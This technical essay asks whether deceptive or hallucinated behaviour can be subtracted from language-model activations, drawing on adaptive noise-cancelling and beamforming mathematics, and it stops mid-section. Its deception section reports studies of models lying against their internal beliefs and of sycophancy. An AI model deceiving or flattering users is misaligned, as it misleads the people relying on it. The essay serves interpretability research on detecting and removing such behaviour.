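# When an unwanted behavioural component can be subtracted from neural activations

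## What does it mean to subtract a behaviour from activations?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. As it runs, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model can read and change before the computation continues. Several methods for making models more honest or more accurate change these numbers. They assume that a false or misleading answer comes from something extra in the activations, and they try to estimate the extra part and subtract it.

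Engineers have subtracted interference from sound, radio and radar for decades. They know fairly exactly when this works, when it leaves some interference behind, and when it destroys the signal as well. Noise-cancelling headphones, for example, have an outside microphone that picks up the noise and very little of the music. Engineers call such a separate measurement a reference signal. Language models have no obvious equivalent, so it is an open question whether anyone can remove an unwanted component from their activations without a clean reference and without also removing computation the model needs.

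### Activations and the residual stream

The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position. In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) worked with three models, whose activations have 768, 3,072 and 4,096 entries.

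Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer reads a running vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. That running vector is the *residual stream*. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

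Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other token positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

An activation is a sum of layer outputs, and each output depends nonlinearly on the stream below it. If a researcher removes something at layer 10, the layers from 11 onwards therefore compute different updates. Writing the activation as a sum also doesn't show that any one of its terms is dishonesty.

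### Directions, probes and contrasts

A direction is a vector of length 1. The reading of an activation $h$ along a direction $v$ is the inner product $v \cdot h$, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The inner product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Most subtraction methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the activation's component along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings. There are clear exceptions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list models in which the days of the week lie on a circle and numbers on a spiral. They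 argue that the assumption has to be tested for each model, layer, concept and dataset. Concept directions may also overlap. A space with 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so some directions must overlap if a model stores more concepts than that, which is plausible but unproven.

Researchers usually find a direction from labelled examples. One tool is a *probe*, a simple, usually linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Yocam and colleagues trained one at every layer to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. At the best layer, the probes scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.90 in the three models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a score shows that the information is in the activation, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. Lee and colleagues find that the literature often blurs this distinction.

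The other common tool is the *contrast direction*, the mean activation on one set of examples minus the mean on another, say dishonest answers minus honest ones. How far to trust it depends on the scatter around the two means. The *covariance matrix* $C$ records that scatter: how much each entry of the activation varies, and which entries vary together. The variance along a direction $v$ is $v^\top C v$, and the sum of the diagonal entries, the trace, is the total variance. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, combine these into a signal-to-noise ratio:

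$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\mu$ is the contrast and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariances of the two sets. Over six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how reliably adding the contrast shifted the model's answers. In artificial data, where they knew the true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the contrast matched that direction.

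The "signal" in that ratio is the behaviour, but for someone who wants to subtract the behaviour, the signal is everything else, which tends to be large. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), activations for the same situation under two different personas had a cosine of about 0.99. The behaviour was a small perturbation on a much larger shared vector. If the wanted part has a hundred times the power (average squared length) of the unwanted part, then losing 1% of the wanted part's power is a loss equal to the unwanted part's total power.

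### The additive model

The model behind subtraction is short:

$$h = s + n, \qquad n = u\,q$$

The *wanted component* $s$ serves the task, and the *unwanted component* $n$ is tied to the behaviour. The direction $q$ is fixed, and the strength $u$ is a number that varies from one activation to the next. Yocam and colleagues explicitly adopt $h = s + n$, with $s$ as grounded content and $n$ as interference associated with hallucination. Much other work relies on the same equation without stating it.

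The equation holds for any $q$ and $u$, because $s$ is simply whatever remains. It becomes a claim about the world only if we take $s$ to be the activation the model would have had if it had done the same task without the behaviour. Nobody observes that activation directly.

A second claim often comes with the first, that $u$ is uncorrelated with $s$. If so, the covariance of the activations is $C_h = C_s + \sigma_u^2\, q q^\top$, where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of $u$. If $u$ and $s$ are correlated, the covariance also has cross terms, and part of the variation belongs to both components.

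### Three ways to subtract

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, to every activation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, do this at one layer and at every token position. Adding $-c\,q$, for some constant $c$, to suppress a behaviour gives $s + (u - c)\,q$. This removes the behaviour exactly where $u = c$. Where the behaviour is absent, $u = 0$ and the edit introduces an error of $-c\,q$.

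Another edit *projects out* the direction. It takes the reading along $q$ and removes all of it:

$$h' = h - (q \cdot h)\,q = s - (q \cdot s)\,q$$

This formula removes the unwanted component completely, whatever its strength, along with any part of $s$ that lay along $q$. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied it at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can add the component back after a single removal. The target was a response mode the paper calls derailing. In one split of the data, 14 responses stopped derailing, 2 started, and 9 still derailed. In the other, 18 stopped, none started, and 5 still derailed. Removing a random direction had no comparable effect, so the choice of direction mattered, but some of the behaviour evidently depended on something else.

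The third edit subtracts an estimate of $n$ that varies with the input. Projection is a crude case that uses the whole reading $q \cdot h$ as the estimate of $u$. Yocam and colleagues use a more selective rule. They pick the 50 entries of the activation with the largest probe weights towards hallucination and record, for each entry, the 80th percentile of its values on correct answers. When the probe's confidence that an answer is hallucinated exceeds 0.45, they subtract from each entry its excess over that percentile, multiplied by the confidence and by 0.9. Otherwise they change nothing, so many activations without the unwanted component stay intact. The estimate still comes entirely from $h$, and they acknowledge that classical noise cancelling would use an independent sensor.

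### Residue and leakage

Suppose the estimate of the unwanted component is some linear function of the activation, $\hat n = W h$. After subtraction the activation is

$$h - W h = s \;-\; W s \;+\; (n - W n)$$

The term $n - Wn$ is the *residue*, the part of the unwanted component that remains after subtraction. The term $Ws$ is the *leakage*, the part of the wanted component that gets into the estimate and is subtracted with it. Because the same matrix $W$ acts on both components, changing it to reduce the residue will usually remove more of $s$ too.

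In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) define successful removal as leaving nothing derived from the unwanted concept and keeping the task's own features undamaged. In practice, they would accept some remnants of the concept but no damage to the task.

In a two-dimensional example, let the unwanted direction be $q = (1, 0)$, and let the wanted component $s$ have strength 10 along $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $s = (6, 8)$. Both $q$ and $p$ have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A perfect subtraction would always return $(6, 8)$.

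| Strength $u$ | Activation $h$ | After adding $-5q$ | After projecting out $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 8) | (1, 8) | (0, 8) |
| 5 | (11, 8) | (6, 8) | (0, 8) |
| 10 | (16, 8) | (11, 8) | (0, 8) |

Subtracting the fixed vector gives the right result in the middle row and misses by 5 in the other two, in opposite directions. Projection removes all of the unwanted component in every row, but it never returns $(6, 8)$ because it also shrinks the wanted component from length 10 to length 8, and its power from 100 to 64. Projecting out $q$ turns $p$ into $p - 0.6q$, whose squared length is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, so 36% of the wanted power is lost. The fraction lost is the square of the cosine between $p$ and $q$, which is 1% at a cosine of 0.1 and 81% at 0.9. The loss is the same in the top row, where there was no unwanted component to remove.

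Now imagine testing the edit by looking for the unwanted component. A probe that reads along $q$ finds exactly zero in every row, and the method appears perfect. It would find zero however much of $s$ had gone, because the projection sets that reading to zero regardless of what produced it. To detect the loss, one has to measure the task, preferably on activations where the behaviour was absent. (An oblique projection can delete $q$ and spare $p$, but only if someone knows $p$.)

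In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers damaged small parts of language models to produce impaired language, then tried to undo the damage by removing a direction associated with each lesion. Across nine lesions, this reduced the average probability of the impaired answer to 0.001, compared with 0.244 when they removed random directions. But removing the direction from the undamaged model also changed the healthy answer in all 54 cases they tried, so they concluded that the apparent repair did not show that the lesions acted through that direction.

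The 36% figure describes the vectors, and the harm to behaviour may be larger or smaller because later layers might barely use the missing part or depend on it entirely. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a list of 67 in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, but the similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in those effects. A small cosine is therefore only weak evidence that side effects will be small. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, get closer to measuring the harm by weighting each change to the activation by how much activations normally vary in that direction. On six benchmarks with one model, their weighted measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy. This is good evidence that the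 geometry matters when directions aren't all treated as equally important.

### Deception and confabulation

*Deception* is a statement or omission that misleads even though the model internally represents the truth. *Confabulation* is a fluent false statement made without intent to mislead. Many papers call it hallucination, and the paper *Confabulation* (2024) notes that researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

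Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured lying separately from inaccuracy. They asked a model the same factual question several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave it a reason to assert something else. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a false belief as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

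*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any output that systematically induces false beliefs as deception, including hallucination. For subtraction, it matters whether the activation contains the truth. In the narrower sense of deception, the truth is there by definition, so removing the interference might uncover it, but in confabulation it may be absent. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist whatever one does at run time from errors on questions that the same model can answer correctly when they are worded differently. Subtraction could conceivably repair the second kind, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In that case, the best one could hope for is that the model admits it doesn't know.

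### What has to be true for subtraction to work

Subtraction works only if the behaviour is an added component. If deceiving someone means using the same computation for a different purpose, there is no underlying $s$ to recover. The experiments on deception and on confabulation provide separate evidence on this question.

Subtraction also requires finding the component's direction, which is harder than finding a direction that separates two sets of examples. And the component has to be uncorrelated with the wanted computation. Correlation is a different problem from the overlap in the example, which came from the angle between $p$ and $q$ and didn't depend on whether their strengths varied together. Suppose dishonest answers also use more of the wanted computation, as they might if a good lie requires keeping track of the truth, and both strengths are higher by 5 in the dishonest examples.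 The contrast direction then points along $p + q$, halfway between the two. Projecting it out removes 80% of the wanted power, up from 36%, and leaves 20% of the unwanted power. Even if $p$ and $q$ were at right angles, projecting out $p + q$ would remove half of each.

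## What does noise cancelling require of its reference signal?

If deception and useful computation rise and fall together, labelled examples alone give a direction that mixes the two. Noise cancelling also uses a second measurement, the reference signal. It deals with simpler quantities too, single numbers that vary over time, so we can work out in a few lines of algebra how much of the signal remains when the reference is imperfect.

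A pilot's microphone in a noisy cockpit picks up both speech $s$ and engine noise $n$. Its output, $d = s + n$, is the *primary input*. A second microphone, placed where it picks up the engine but ideally not the voice, supplies the reference signal $x$. The noise reaches the two microphones by different paths, so the two versions differ in loudness, timing and tone, and subtracting one directly from the other may increase the noise. In *Adaptive noise cancelling*, Widrow, Glover and colleagues (1975) passed the reference through an adjustable filter, subtracted the filter's output from the primary input, and adjusted the filter to minimise the power of the remainder.

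The filter's output is a weighted sum, $y = w^\top x$, where the vector $x$ holds the most recent reference samples and $w$ holds their weights. Putting weight on an older sample delays the noise, and spreading weight across several samples changes its tone. With several reference microphones, $x$ holds samples from all of them. Widrow and Winter, in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, point out that adaptive filters and artificial neurons both compute this kind of weighted sum. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation. The algebra below therefore applies to activations too, with examples in place of moments in time, as long as there is a reference to use as $x$.

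### Why minimising power recovers the signal

The canceller's output is $e = s + n - y$. Writing $E[\cdot]$ for an average over time, its power is

$$E[e^2] = E[s^2] + E[(n-y)^2] + 2E[sn] - 2E[sy]$$

The first term is the power of the speech signal, which doesn't depend on the weights. The usual proof then assumes that the signal is uncorrelated with the noise, so $E[sn] = 0$, and with the reference, so $E[sy] = w^\top E[sx] = 0$. The only term left that depends on the weights is $E[(n-y)^2]$, so the weights that minimise the output power also bring $y$ as close as possible to $n$. Because $e - s = n - y$, they also bring the output as close as possible to $s$.

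Noise cancelling doesn't require knowing what the speech or the noise sounds like, or the path between the microphones. Widrow and colleagues showed that if the reference contains none of the signal, and some other conditions hold, the canceller can remove essentially all the noise without distorting the signal.

Of the two correlations assumed to be zero, only $E[sx]$ can move the minimum, because $E[sn]$ doesn't depend on the weights. But a useful reference has to resemble the noise, so a signal that is correlated with the noise will usually be correlated with the reference too. The proof also treats the weights $w$ as fixed when it takes them outside the average, which will be a problem later, when the weights change quickly.

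### Finding the weights

Multiplying out the output power gives

$$E[(d - w^\top x)^2] = E[d^2] - 2w^\top p + w^\top R\, w, \qquad R = E[x x^\top], \quad p = E[d\,x]$$

The matrix $R$ records how the reference samples vary together, and the vector $p$ records how each of them varies with the primary input. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $2Rw - 2p$. Setting it to zero gives the *Wiener solution*, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener:

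$$w^* = R^{-1} p$$

This requires that no entry of $x$ is an exact weighted sum of the others. With a single weight, the formula is $w^* = E[dx]/E[x^2]$. If the engine is half as loud in the pilot's microphone as in the reference, and nothing else is wrong, $w^* = 0.5$.

Any problem caused by the signal enters through the vector $p$. Since $d = s + n$, this vector equals $E[nx] + E[sx]$, and only the first term involves the noise. The formula treats the whole sum as noise to be cancelled.

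Computing $R$ and $p$ takes a long recording, and the answer goes out of date when the pilot turns around. The *least mean squares* (LMS) algorithm instead adjusts the weights after every sample. It replaces the average power $E[e^2]$ with the latest value $e^2$, whose gradient is $-2e\,x$, and takes a small step of size $\mu$ downhill:

$$w(t+1) = w(t) + 2\mu\, e(t)\, x(t)$$

If the output and the reference tend to be positive together, some of the reference is still in the output, and the weight goes up. On average the weights stop moving when $E[e\,x] = 0$. Substituting $e = d - w^\top x$ turns this into $p - Rw = 0$, which is the Wiener solution again. With one weight, the average weight converges to this solution if $\mu$ is below $1/E[x^2]$ and diverges if $\mu$ is above it.

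A finished canceller's output is always uncorrelated with its reference, because that is the success criterion for LMS. This is true whether the canceller has removed noise or speech, so a linear test for traces of the reference in the output can't distinguish a good canceller from a bad one. Similarly, a probe along a projected-out direction always reads zero.

### A reference that misses some of the noise

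Suppose the reference microphone picks up the engine plus some unrelated hiss of its own, $x = n + v$, with powers $N$ and $V$. It picks up no speech. Then $w^* = N/(N+V)$, and the noise power left in the output is

$$E[(n - w^* x)^2] = \frac{NV}{N+V}$$

The remaining noise power is a fraction $V/(N+V)$ of the original. This equals $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reference and the noise. A correlation of 0.7 leaves 51% of the noise power. Removing 90% (a 10-decibel reduction) requires a correlation of about 0.95, and removing 99% requires 0.995.

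In all these cases, an incomplete reference leaves some of the noise behind but doesn't damage the speech. The Wiener solution even reduces the weight to avoid adding too much hiss. Incompleteness is therefore the safe kind of flaw when we aren't sure how good a reference is.

### A reference that contains the signal

Leakage is more dangerous. Suppose some of the pilot's voice reaches the reference microphone. After scaling the reference so that the noise has the same strength in both inputs, write

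$$d = s + n, \qquad x = n + \beta s$$

where $\beta$ is the leakage, $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated, and their powers are $S$ and $N$. The Wiener weight is

$$w^* = \frac{E[dx]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{N + \beta S}{N + \beta^2 S}$$

and the output is

$$e = (1 - \beta w^*)\,s + (1 - w^*)\,n = \frac{N(1-\beta)}{N + \beta^2 S}\; s \;-\; \frac{\beta S (1-\beta)}{N + \beta^2 S}\; n$$

Squaring the two coefficients and multiplying by the powers gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the output. Almost everything cancels, leaving

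$$\text{SNR}_{\text{out}} = \frac{N}{\beta^2 S} = \frac{1}{\text{SNR}_{\text{ref}}}$$

The output is as clean as the reference is dirty. How noisy the primary input was makes no difference except through $S$ and $N$.

Let $S = N = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1 to about 11, but the coefficient on the signal falls to $0.7/1.09 = 0.64$, so 59% of the signal's power is lost. The canceller uses a weight of 1.19, although a weight of exactly 1 would have removed all the noise and left $0.7s$, with a power of 0.49. It goes past 1 because it minimises total output power, which is 0.45 at 1.19. The extra weight removes more signal power than it adds noise power, and the noise in the output has the opposite sign to the original.

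The same leakage does much more harm when the wanted signal is much stronger than the noise. The table compares a signal with the same power as the noise to one with a hundred times the noise's power.

| Leakage $\beta$ | Signal power lost, $S = N$ | Output SNR (input 1) | Signal power lost, $S = 100N$ | Output SNR (input 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 10,000 | 4% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 100 | 80% | 1 |
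| 0.3 | 59% | 11 | 99.5% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 100% | no output | 100% | no output |

With the strong signal and 10% leakage, the weight is 5.5. The signal's power drops from 100 to about 20, and the noise's power rises from 1 to about 20. The output's signal-to-noise ratio, $N/(\beta^2 S)$, is higher than the input's, $S/N$, only if $\beta < N/S$. When the signal has 100 times the noise's power, any leakage above 1% therefore makes the ratio worse. At exactly 1%, the canceller inverts the noise and leaves its power about the same.

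The right half of the table probably applies to activations, because in the sycophancy study the shared vector was much larger than the behavioural component. A reference taken from the same activation, such as a probe's reading, would have to contain almost none of that shared vector.

At $\beta = 1$ the reference and the primary input are identical, so the weight is 1 and the output is zero. Using the mixture as its own reference, without any further assumption, gives this result. Yocam and colleagues' method avoids it because the method's labels and thresholds restrict what it can subtract.

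A loss of signal power matters more when it is uneven. If the canceller reduced the whole voice by the same factor, the pilot's listeners could turn up the volume. But real leakage of the voice into the reference varies with frequency, so some parts of the voice lose more power than others and amplification can't restore the balance. Activations have the same problem, except that the loss varies by direction instead of frequency. Leakage into the reference is common in practice. For example, electrodes near the eyes serve as references for removing eye movements from brain recordings, but they also pick up brain activity.

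### Signal and noise that vary together

A perfectly clean reference microphone doesn't rule out damage. Suppose it records the noise exactly, $x = n$, but the signal and the noise have a correlation $r$, so that $E[sn] = r\sqrt{SN}$. Perhaps the pilot speaks louder when the engine does something alarming. (More exactly, the waveforms themselves have to be correlated. Loudness alone isn't enough.) Now

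$$w^* = \frac{N + r\sqrt{SN}}{N} = 1 + r\sqrt{S/N}, \qquad e = s - r\sqrt{S/N}\;n$$

The power of this output is

$$E[e^2] = S - 2r^2 S + r^2 S = (1 - r^2)\,S$$

The canceller has removed the noise and, with it, the part of the signal that the noise predicts. That part is a fraction $r^2$ of the signal's power, so a correlation of 0.5 means losing 25%. A weight of 1 would have returned $s$ exactly, but minimising output power leads to a larger weight.

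The damage can be large relative to the noise. With $S = 100$, $N = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the weight is 6, and the output differs from $s$ by an error with a power of 25, compared with 1 for the untreated input. In general, the error power after cancelling is $r^2 S$, so the canceller reduces the error only if $r^2$ is below $N/S$. At these powers, that means a correlation below 0.1. The leakage condition was stricter, at 0.01, but leakage and correlation are separate faults, so checking that a reference is clean doesn't establish that the signal and the noise are uncorrelated.

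If the reference also picks up some of the signal, a good remedy is to update the filter only during pauses in the signal, if it has them. *Adaptive noise cancellation in a fighter cockpit environment* (1984) put the reference microphone on the outside of the pilot's oxygen mask, where it could still pick up some speech, and updated the filter only while the pilot was silent. The canceller removed more than 10 decibels of noise with little distortion of the speech.

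Setting the weight during silence helps because the primary input and the reference are then both $n$, so the weight settles at 1. With the weight frozen there, the filter completely recovers a signal that is correlated with the noise, provided none of the signal leaks into the reference. If a fraction $\beta$ of the signal does leak, the output is $(1-\beta)s$. At $\beta = 0.3$ the canceller still loses 51% of the signal power, but it no longer overshoots and no noise remains.

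To apply this method to deception, a researcher would need activations that contain the deceptive component but no wanted computation. Such activations are hard to imagine, because a model deceives someone while answering a question or carrying out a task. Deception probably has no equivalent of a pause in speech, when only the noise is present.

### The fetal heartbeat

The best-known demonstration of the canceller had far more favourable conditions. Doctors record a fetus's heartbeat with electrodes on the mother's abdomen, which also pick up her own heartbeat. Hers typically has two to ten times the amplitude of the fetal one, and so 4 to 100 times the power. Widrow and colleagues used one abdominal lead as the primary input and four leads on the mother's chest as references. The canceller filtered the chest signals and subtracted them from the abdominal signal, after which the fetal heartbeat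 stood out clearly.

Using four chest leads made sense because the heart's electrical activity has a somewhat different shape at each place on the skin. A single chest lead might miss part of what reaches the abdomen, and that part would remain after subtraction. Adding leads makes it more likely that some weighted combination matches the interference.

Anatomy nearly meets the other requirements. Mother and fetus have separate hearts beating at different rates, so the correlation between the two signals is close to zero over a long recording. The mother's chest is close to her own heart and relatively far from the fetus's, which keeps leakage small. The interference is also stronger than the wanted signal. If the mother's signal has 25 times the power of the fetal one and the leakage is 0.05, the formulas give a loss of about 10% of the fetal power and raise the signal-to-noise ratio from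 0.04 to 10,000, though other noise would keep a real recording well below that. If the wanted signal instead has 25 times the power of the interference, the same leakage lowers the ratio from 25 to 16.

Even so, source separation is a better tool than the canceller for extracting a fetal ECG. *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction* (Zarzoso and Nandi, 2001) compared the two on real recordings. Source separation, which doesn't designate any lead as a reference, was more robust, even though the canceller had its optimal Wiener weights and so wasn't limited by slow or noisy adaptation.

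### Using a delayed copy as the reference

Widrow and colleagues also separated a sine wave from broadband noise using only one input, with a delayed copy of that input as the reference. An undelayed copy would be the $\beta = 1$ case and would cancel everything. A steady sine wave is predictable from its own past, but broadband noise soon becomes unrelated to its earlier values, so a filter given the delayed copy can reproduce only the sine wave. The filter's output is an estimate of the sine wave, and subtracting it from the input leaves mostly the noise.

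In *An Analysis of the LMS Adaptive Filter Used as a Spectral Line Enhancer* (1975), Zeidler and Chabries worked out how well this does. Let the sine wave have power $P$ and the noise have power $\sigma^2$, with every noise sample unrelated to the others. A filter with $M$ weights that passes the sine wave at a fraction $a$ of its amplitude must let through noise with a power of at least $2a^2\sigma^2/M$, which it achieves by spreading the work evenly over its weights. The power remaining after subtraction is

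$$(1-a)^2 P + \sigma^2 + \frac{2a^2\sigma^2}{M}$$

and the value of $a$ that minimises it is

$$a = \frac{P}{P + 2\sigma^2/M}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio in the filter's output is $a^2P$ divided by $2a^2\sigma^2/M$, or $M/2$ times the original ratio. As Zeidler and Chabries found, the improvement depends only on the number of weights, not on how strong the noise was. Four weights double the ratio. A hundred weights would raise a ratio of 0.1 to 5 and pass the sine wave at 83% of its amplitude.

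The fraction $a$ is close to 1 for a strong sine wave and close to 0 for a weak one, and it equals 1/2 at $P = 2\sigma^2/M$. If the input contains several well-separated tones, the filter therefore extracts the strong ones and leaves the weak ones in the noise. It removes interference well only if the interference is among the strong tones.

A delayed copy of the signal can replace the clean reference from a second microphone, but only under the strong assumption that some delay is long enough for one component to become unrelated to its past and short enough for the other to remain predictable. The algebra is the same whichever component is wanted. Widrow and colleagues suggested using the method to remove tape hum or turntable rumble from recordings, where the hum is predictable and the music supposedly isn't. A long organ note would also be predictable, so the filter would subtract it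 along with the hum.

In a language model, the obvious candidate for a delayed copy is the activations at earlier tokens. A tendency to deceive might well persist through a whole answer and be predictable from them, but the subject, the language, the user's instructions and the facts established so far also persist. Cancelling everything that earlier activations predict would therefore remove much of the wanted computation, unless there were another way to tell which persistent components are unwanted.

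### What goes wrong when the filter adapts quickly

So far the weights have been fixed at their final values. LMS changes them by $2\mu\,e\,x$ at each step, and $e$ contains the wanted signal $s$. The weights therefore depend on $s$, so taking them outside the average, as the proof does, is no longer valid. As a result, $E[s\,w^\top x]$ can differ from zero even if $s$ and $x$ are completely uncorrelated.

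Widrow, Duvall and colleagues (1982), in *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas*, analysed a case where the effect has an exact form. The reference is a pure cosine wave of amplitude $C$ and frequency $\omega_0$, in radians per sample, and the filter has two weights, one on the wave and one on a copy shifted by a quarter cycle. Follow a single pulse of size 1 in the output at time $k$. It changes the first weight by $2\mu C\cos(\omega_0 k + \varphi)$ and the second by $2\mu C\sin(\omega_0 k + \varphi)$, up to a sign that cancels later, where $\varphi$ is the phase of the wave. The changes stay in the weights. At a later time $j$ each weight multiplies its reference again, and the sum is

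$$2\mu C^2\left[\cos(\omega_0 k+\varphi)\cos(\omega_0 j+\varphi) + \sin(\omega_0 k+\varphi)\sin(\omega_0 j+\varphi)\right] = 2\mu C^2\cos(\omega_0(j-k))$$

The phase has dropped out, and only the time since the pulse matters. This means that the path from the output back to the subtracted estimate acts as an ordinary fixed filter, although the weights are changing all the time. Closing the feedback loop gives the response from the primary input to the output:

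$$H(z) = \frac{z^2 - 2z\cos\omega_0 + 1}{z^2 - 2(1-\mu C^2)\,z\cos\omega_0 + 1 - 2\mu C^2}$$

To read off the response at a frequency $\omega$, set $z = e^{i\omega}$. At $\omega_0$ the numerator is zero, so nothing at that frequency gets through. Far from $\omega_0$, if $\mu C^2$ is small, the numerator and denominator nearly match and the input passes almost unchanged. In between lies a *notch*, a band of frequencies that the canceller weakens whether they come from the noise or from the wanted signal. Between the points where half the power survives, its width is

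$$\text{width} \approx \frac{\mu C^2 F}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi\tau}\ \text{Hz}$$

where $F$ is the number of samples per second and $\tau$ is the time constant with which the output power settles.

At 8,000 samples per second, a canceller with a time constant of 62.5 milliseconds cuts a notch about 2.5 Hz wide, which few listeners would notice in speech. One that adapts fifty times faster, with a time constant of 1.25 milliseconds, cuts a notch about 127 Hz wide. It will follow changes in the noise much better but also remove a noticeable part of the voice.

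Widrow and colleagues checked the formula by feeding in a cosine wave at 512 different frequencies. The measured notch width was within 2% of the prediction. When the input was near the reference frequency, the weights kept oscillating at the difference between the input and reference frequencies, which turned the reference into a copy of the input that the canceller could subtract. In a second experiment, the primary input was white noise unrelated to the reference, and the notch still appeared, so the canceller was removing part of an input that contained no interference.

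Shensa (1980), in *Non-Wiener solutions of the adaptive noise canceller with a noisy reference*, replaced the pure reference wave with a wave in white noise and found that the depth of the notch then depends on the primary input as well as on the reference. The canceller no longer acts as one fixed filter, so the damage to one signal can't be inferred from the damage to another. In antenna arrays, which prompted the 1982 analysis, fast adaptation can also cancel the signal the array is supposed to receive.

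Slower adaptation narrows the notch, because each weight then reflects a longer stretch of data, over which chance resemblances between the references and the wanted component average out. A fit made all at once gets the same benefit from using many more examples than weights. With $m$ examples and $k$ references unrelated to the wanted component, a least-squares fit still removes a fraction $k/m$ of that component's power on average, because the references span $k$ of the $m$ dimensions in which the examples can vary. With 8,192 examples and 4,096 references, the number of activation entries in one of the models discussed earlier, the fit removes half the wanted component's power on average. The chance resemblances don't carry over to new examples, where the same weights add an error about as large as the wanted component if the references are Gaussian.

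## Can a reference be made by blocking out the wanted signal?

An array of sensors can supply its own reference. If engineers know the pattern in which the wanted signal reaches the sensors, they can combine the readings so that the wanted signal cancels and everything else stays. They then don't need a second microphone beside the engine or a pause in the speech. This technique, part of *beamforming*, requires precise knowledge of the wanted signal instead of a clean measurement of the unwanted one. In a language model, the sensors would be the coordinates of an activation, and the pattern would be the direction that carries the wanted computation.

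### Aiming an array

Sound from straight ahead reaches a row of ten microphones all at once, while sound from the side reaches them one after another. The simplest beamformer in *Beamforming Techniques for Multichannel audio Signal Separation* (Hidri, Meddeb and colleagues, 2012) is delay-and-sum, which delays each microphone's signal until sound from the chosen direction lines up, then adds the signals. Dividing the sum by ten leaves the wanted sound unchanged and cuts the power of noise that is independent between microphones to a tenth. Sound from other directions partly cancels, but a loud source off to one side can still get through.

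At a single frequency a delay is just a phase shift, which a complex number can express. The readings at one moment are then

$$h = a\,s + v$$

where $h$ lists the $M$ readings, $s$ is the wanted signal and $v$ is all the interference and noise. The *array response vector* $a$ is the pattern that the wanted source produces across the sensors. For sound from straight ahead, every entry of $a$ is 1. (Array engineers call $a$ a steering vector, but it has nothing to do with the steering vectors that researchers add to activations.) The beamformer's output is the weighted sum $w^H h$. The $H$ means transposing and taking complex conjugates, so for real numbers, such as those in an activation, $w^H h$ is the ordinary inner product.

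### Minimum-variance weights

Delay-and-sum weights ignore the data. A minimum-variance beamformer uses the covariance of the readings, $R = E[hh^H]$, to find weights that pass the wanted signal at full strength and otherwise let through as little power as possible:

$$\text{minimise } w^H R\, w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^H a = 1$$

At the minimum, no small change to $w$ that respects the constraint can lower the power. The changes that respect it are the ones at right angles to $a$, so $Rw$ must be parallel to $a$. That makes $w$ a multiple of $R^{-1}a$, and the constraint fixes the multiple:

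$$w = \frac{R^{-1}a}{a^H R^{-1} a}$$

Engineers call these the *Capon weights*. The matrix $R$ includes the wanted signal, but this is harmless if $a$ is exact. The constraint fixes how much power the wanted signal contributes to the output, so the weights can reduce the total only by reducing the rest. *Principles of minimum variance robust adaptive beamforming design* (Vorobyov, 2013) shows that the weights are then the same, up to scale, as those computed from the covariance of $v$ alone. The proof requires that $R$ be known perfectly and that the signal be uncorrelated with the interference.

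In the earlier two-dimensional example, the wanted direction was $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the unwanted one was $q = (1, 0)$. If $a = p$ and the unwanted component is much stronger than any background noise, the Capon weights are close to $(0, 1.25)$. Their inner product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $q$, so they recover the wanted strength of 10 in every row of that table. This is the oblique projection, which could not be computed without knowing $p$.

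This method amplifies background noise because its weight vector is longer than 1. When the cosine between $p$ and $q$ is 0.6, the noise power increases by a factor of $1/(1 - 0.6^2) = 1.56$. If the cosine were 0.99, the factor would be about 50.

### A fixed beam, a blocking matrix and a canceller

The *generalized sidelobe canceller* computes the same weights in a form that makes the reference visible. It has three parts.

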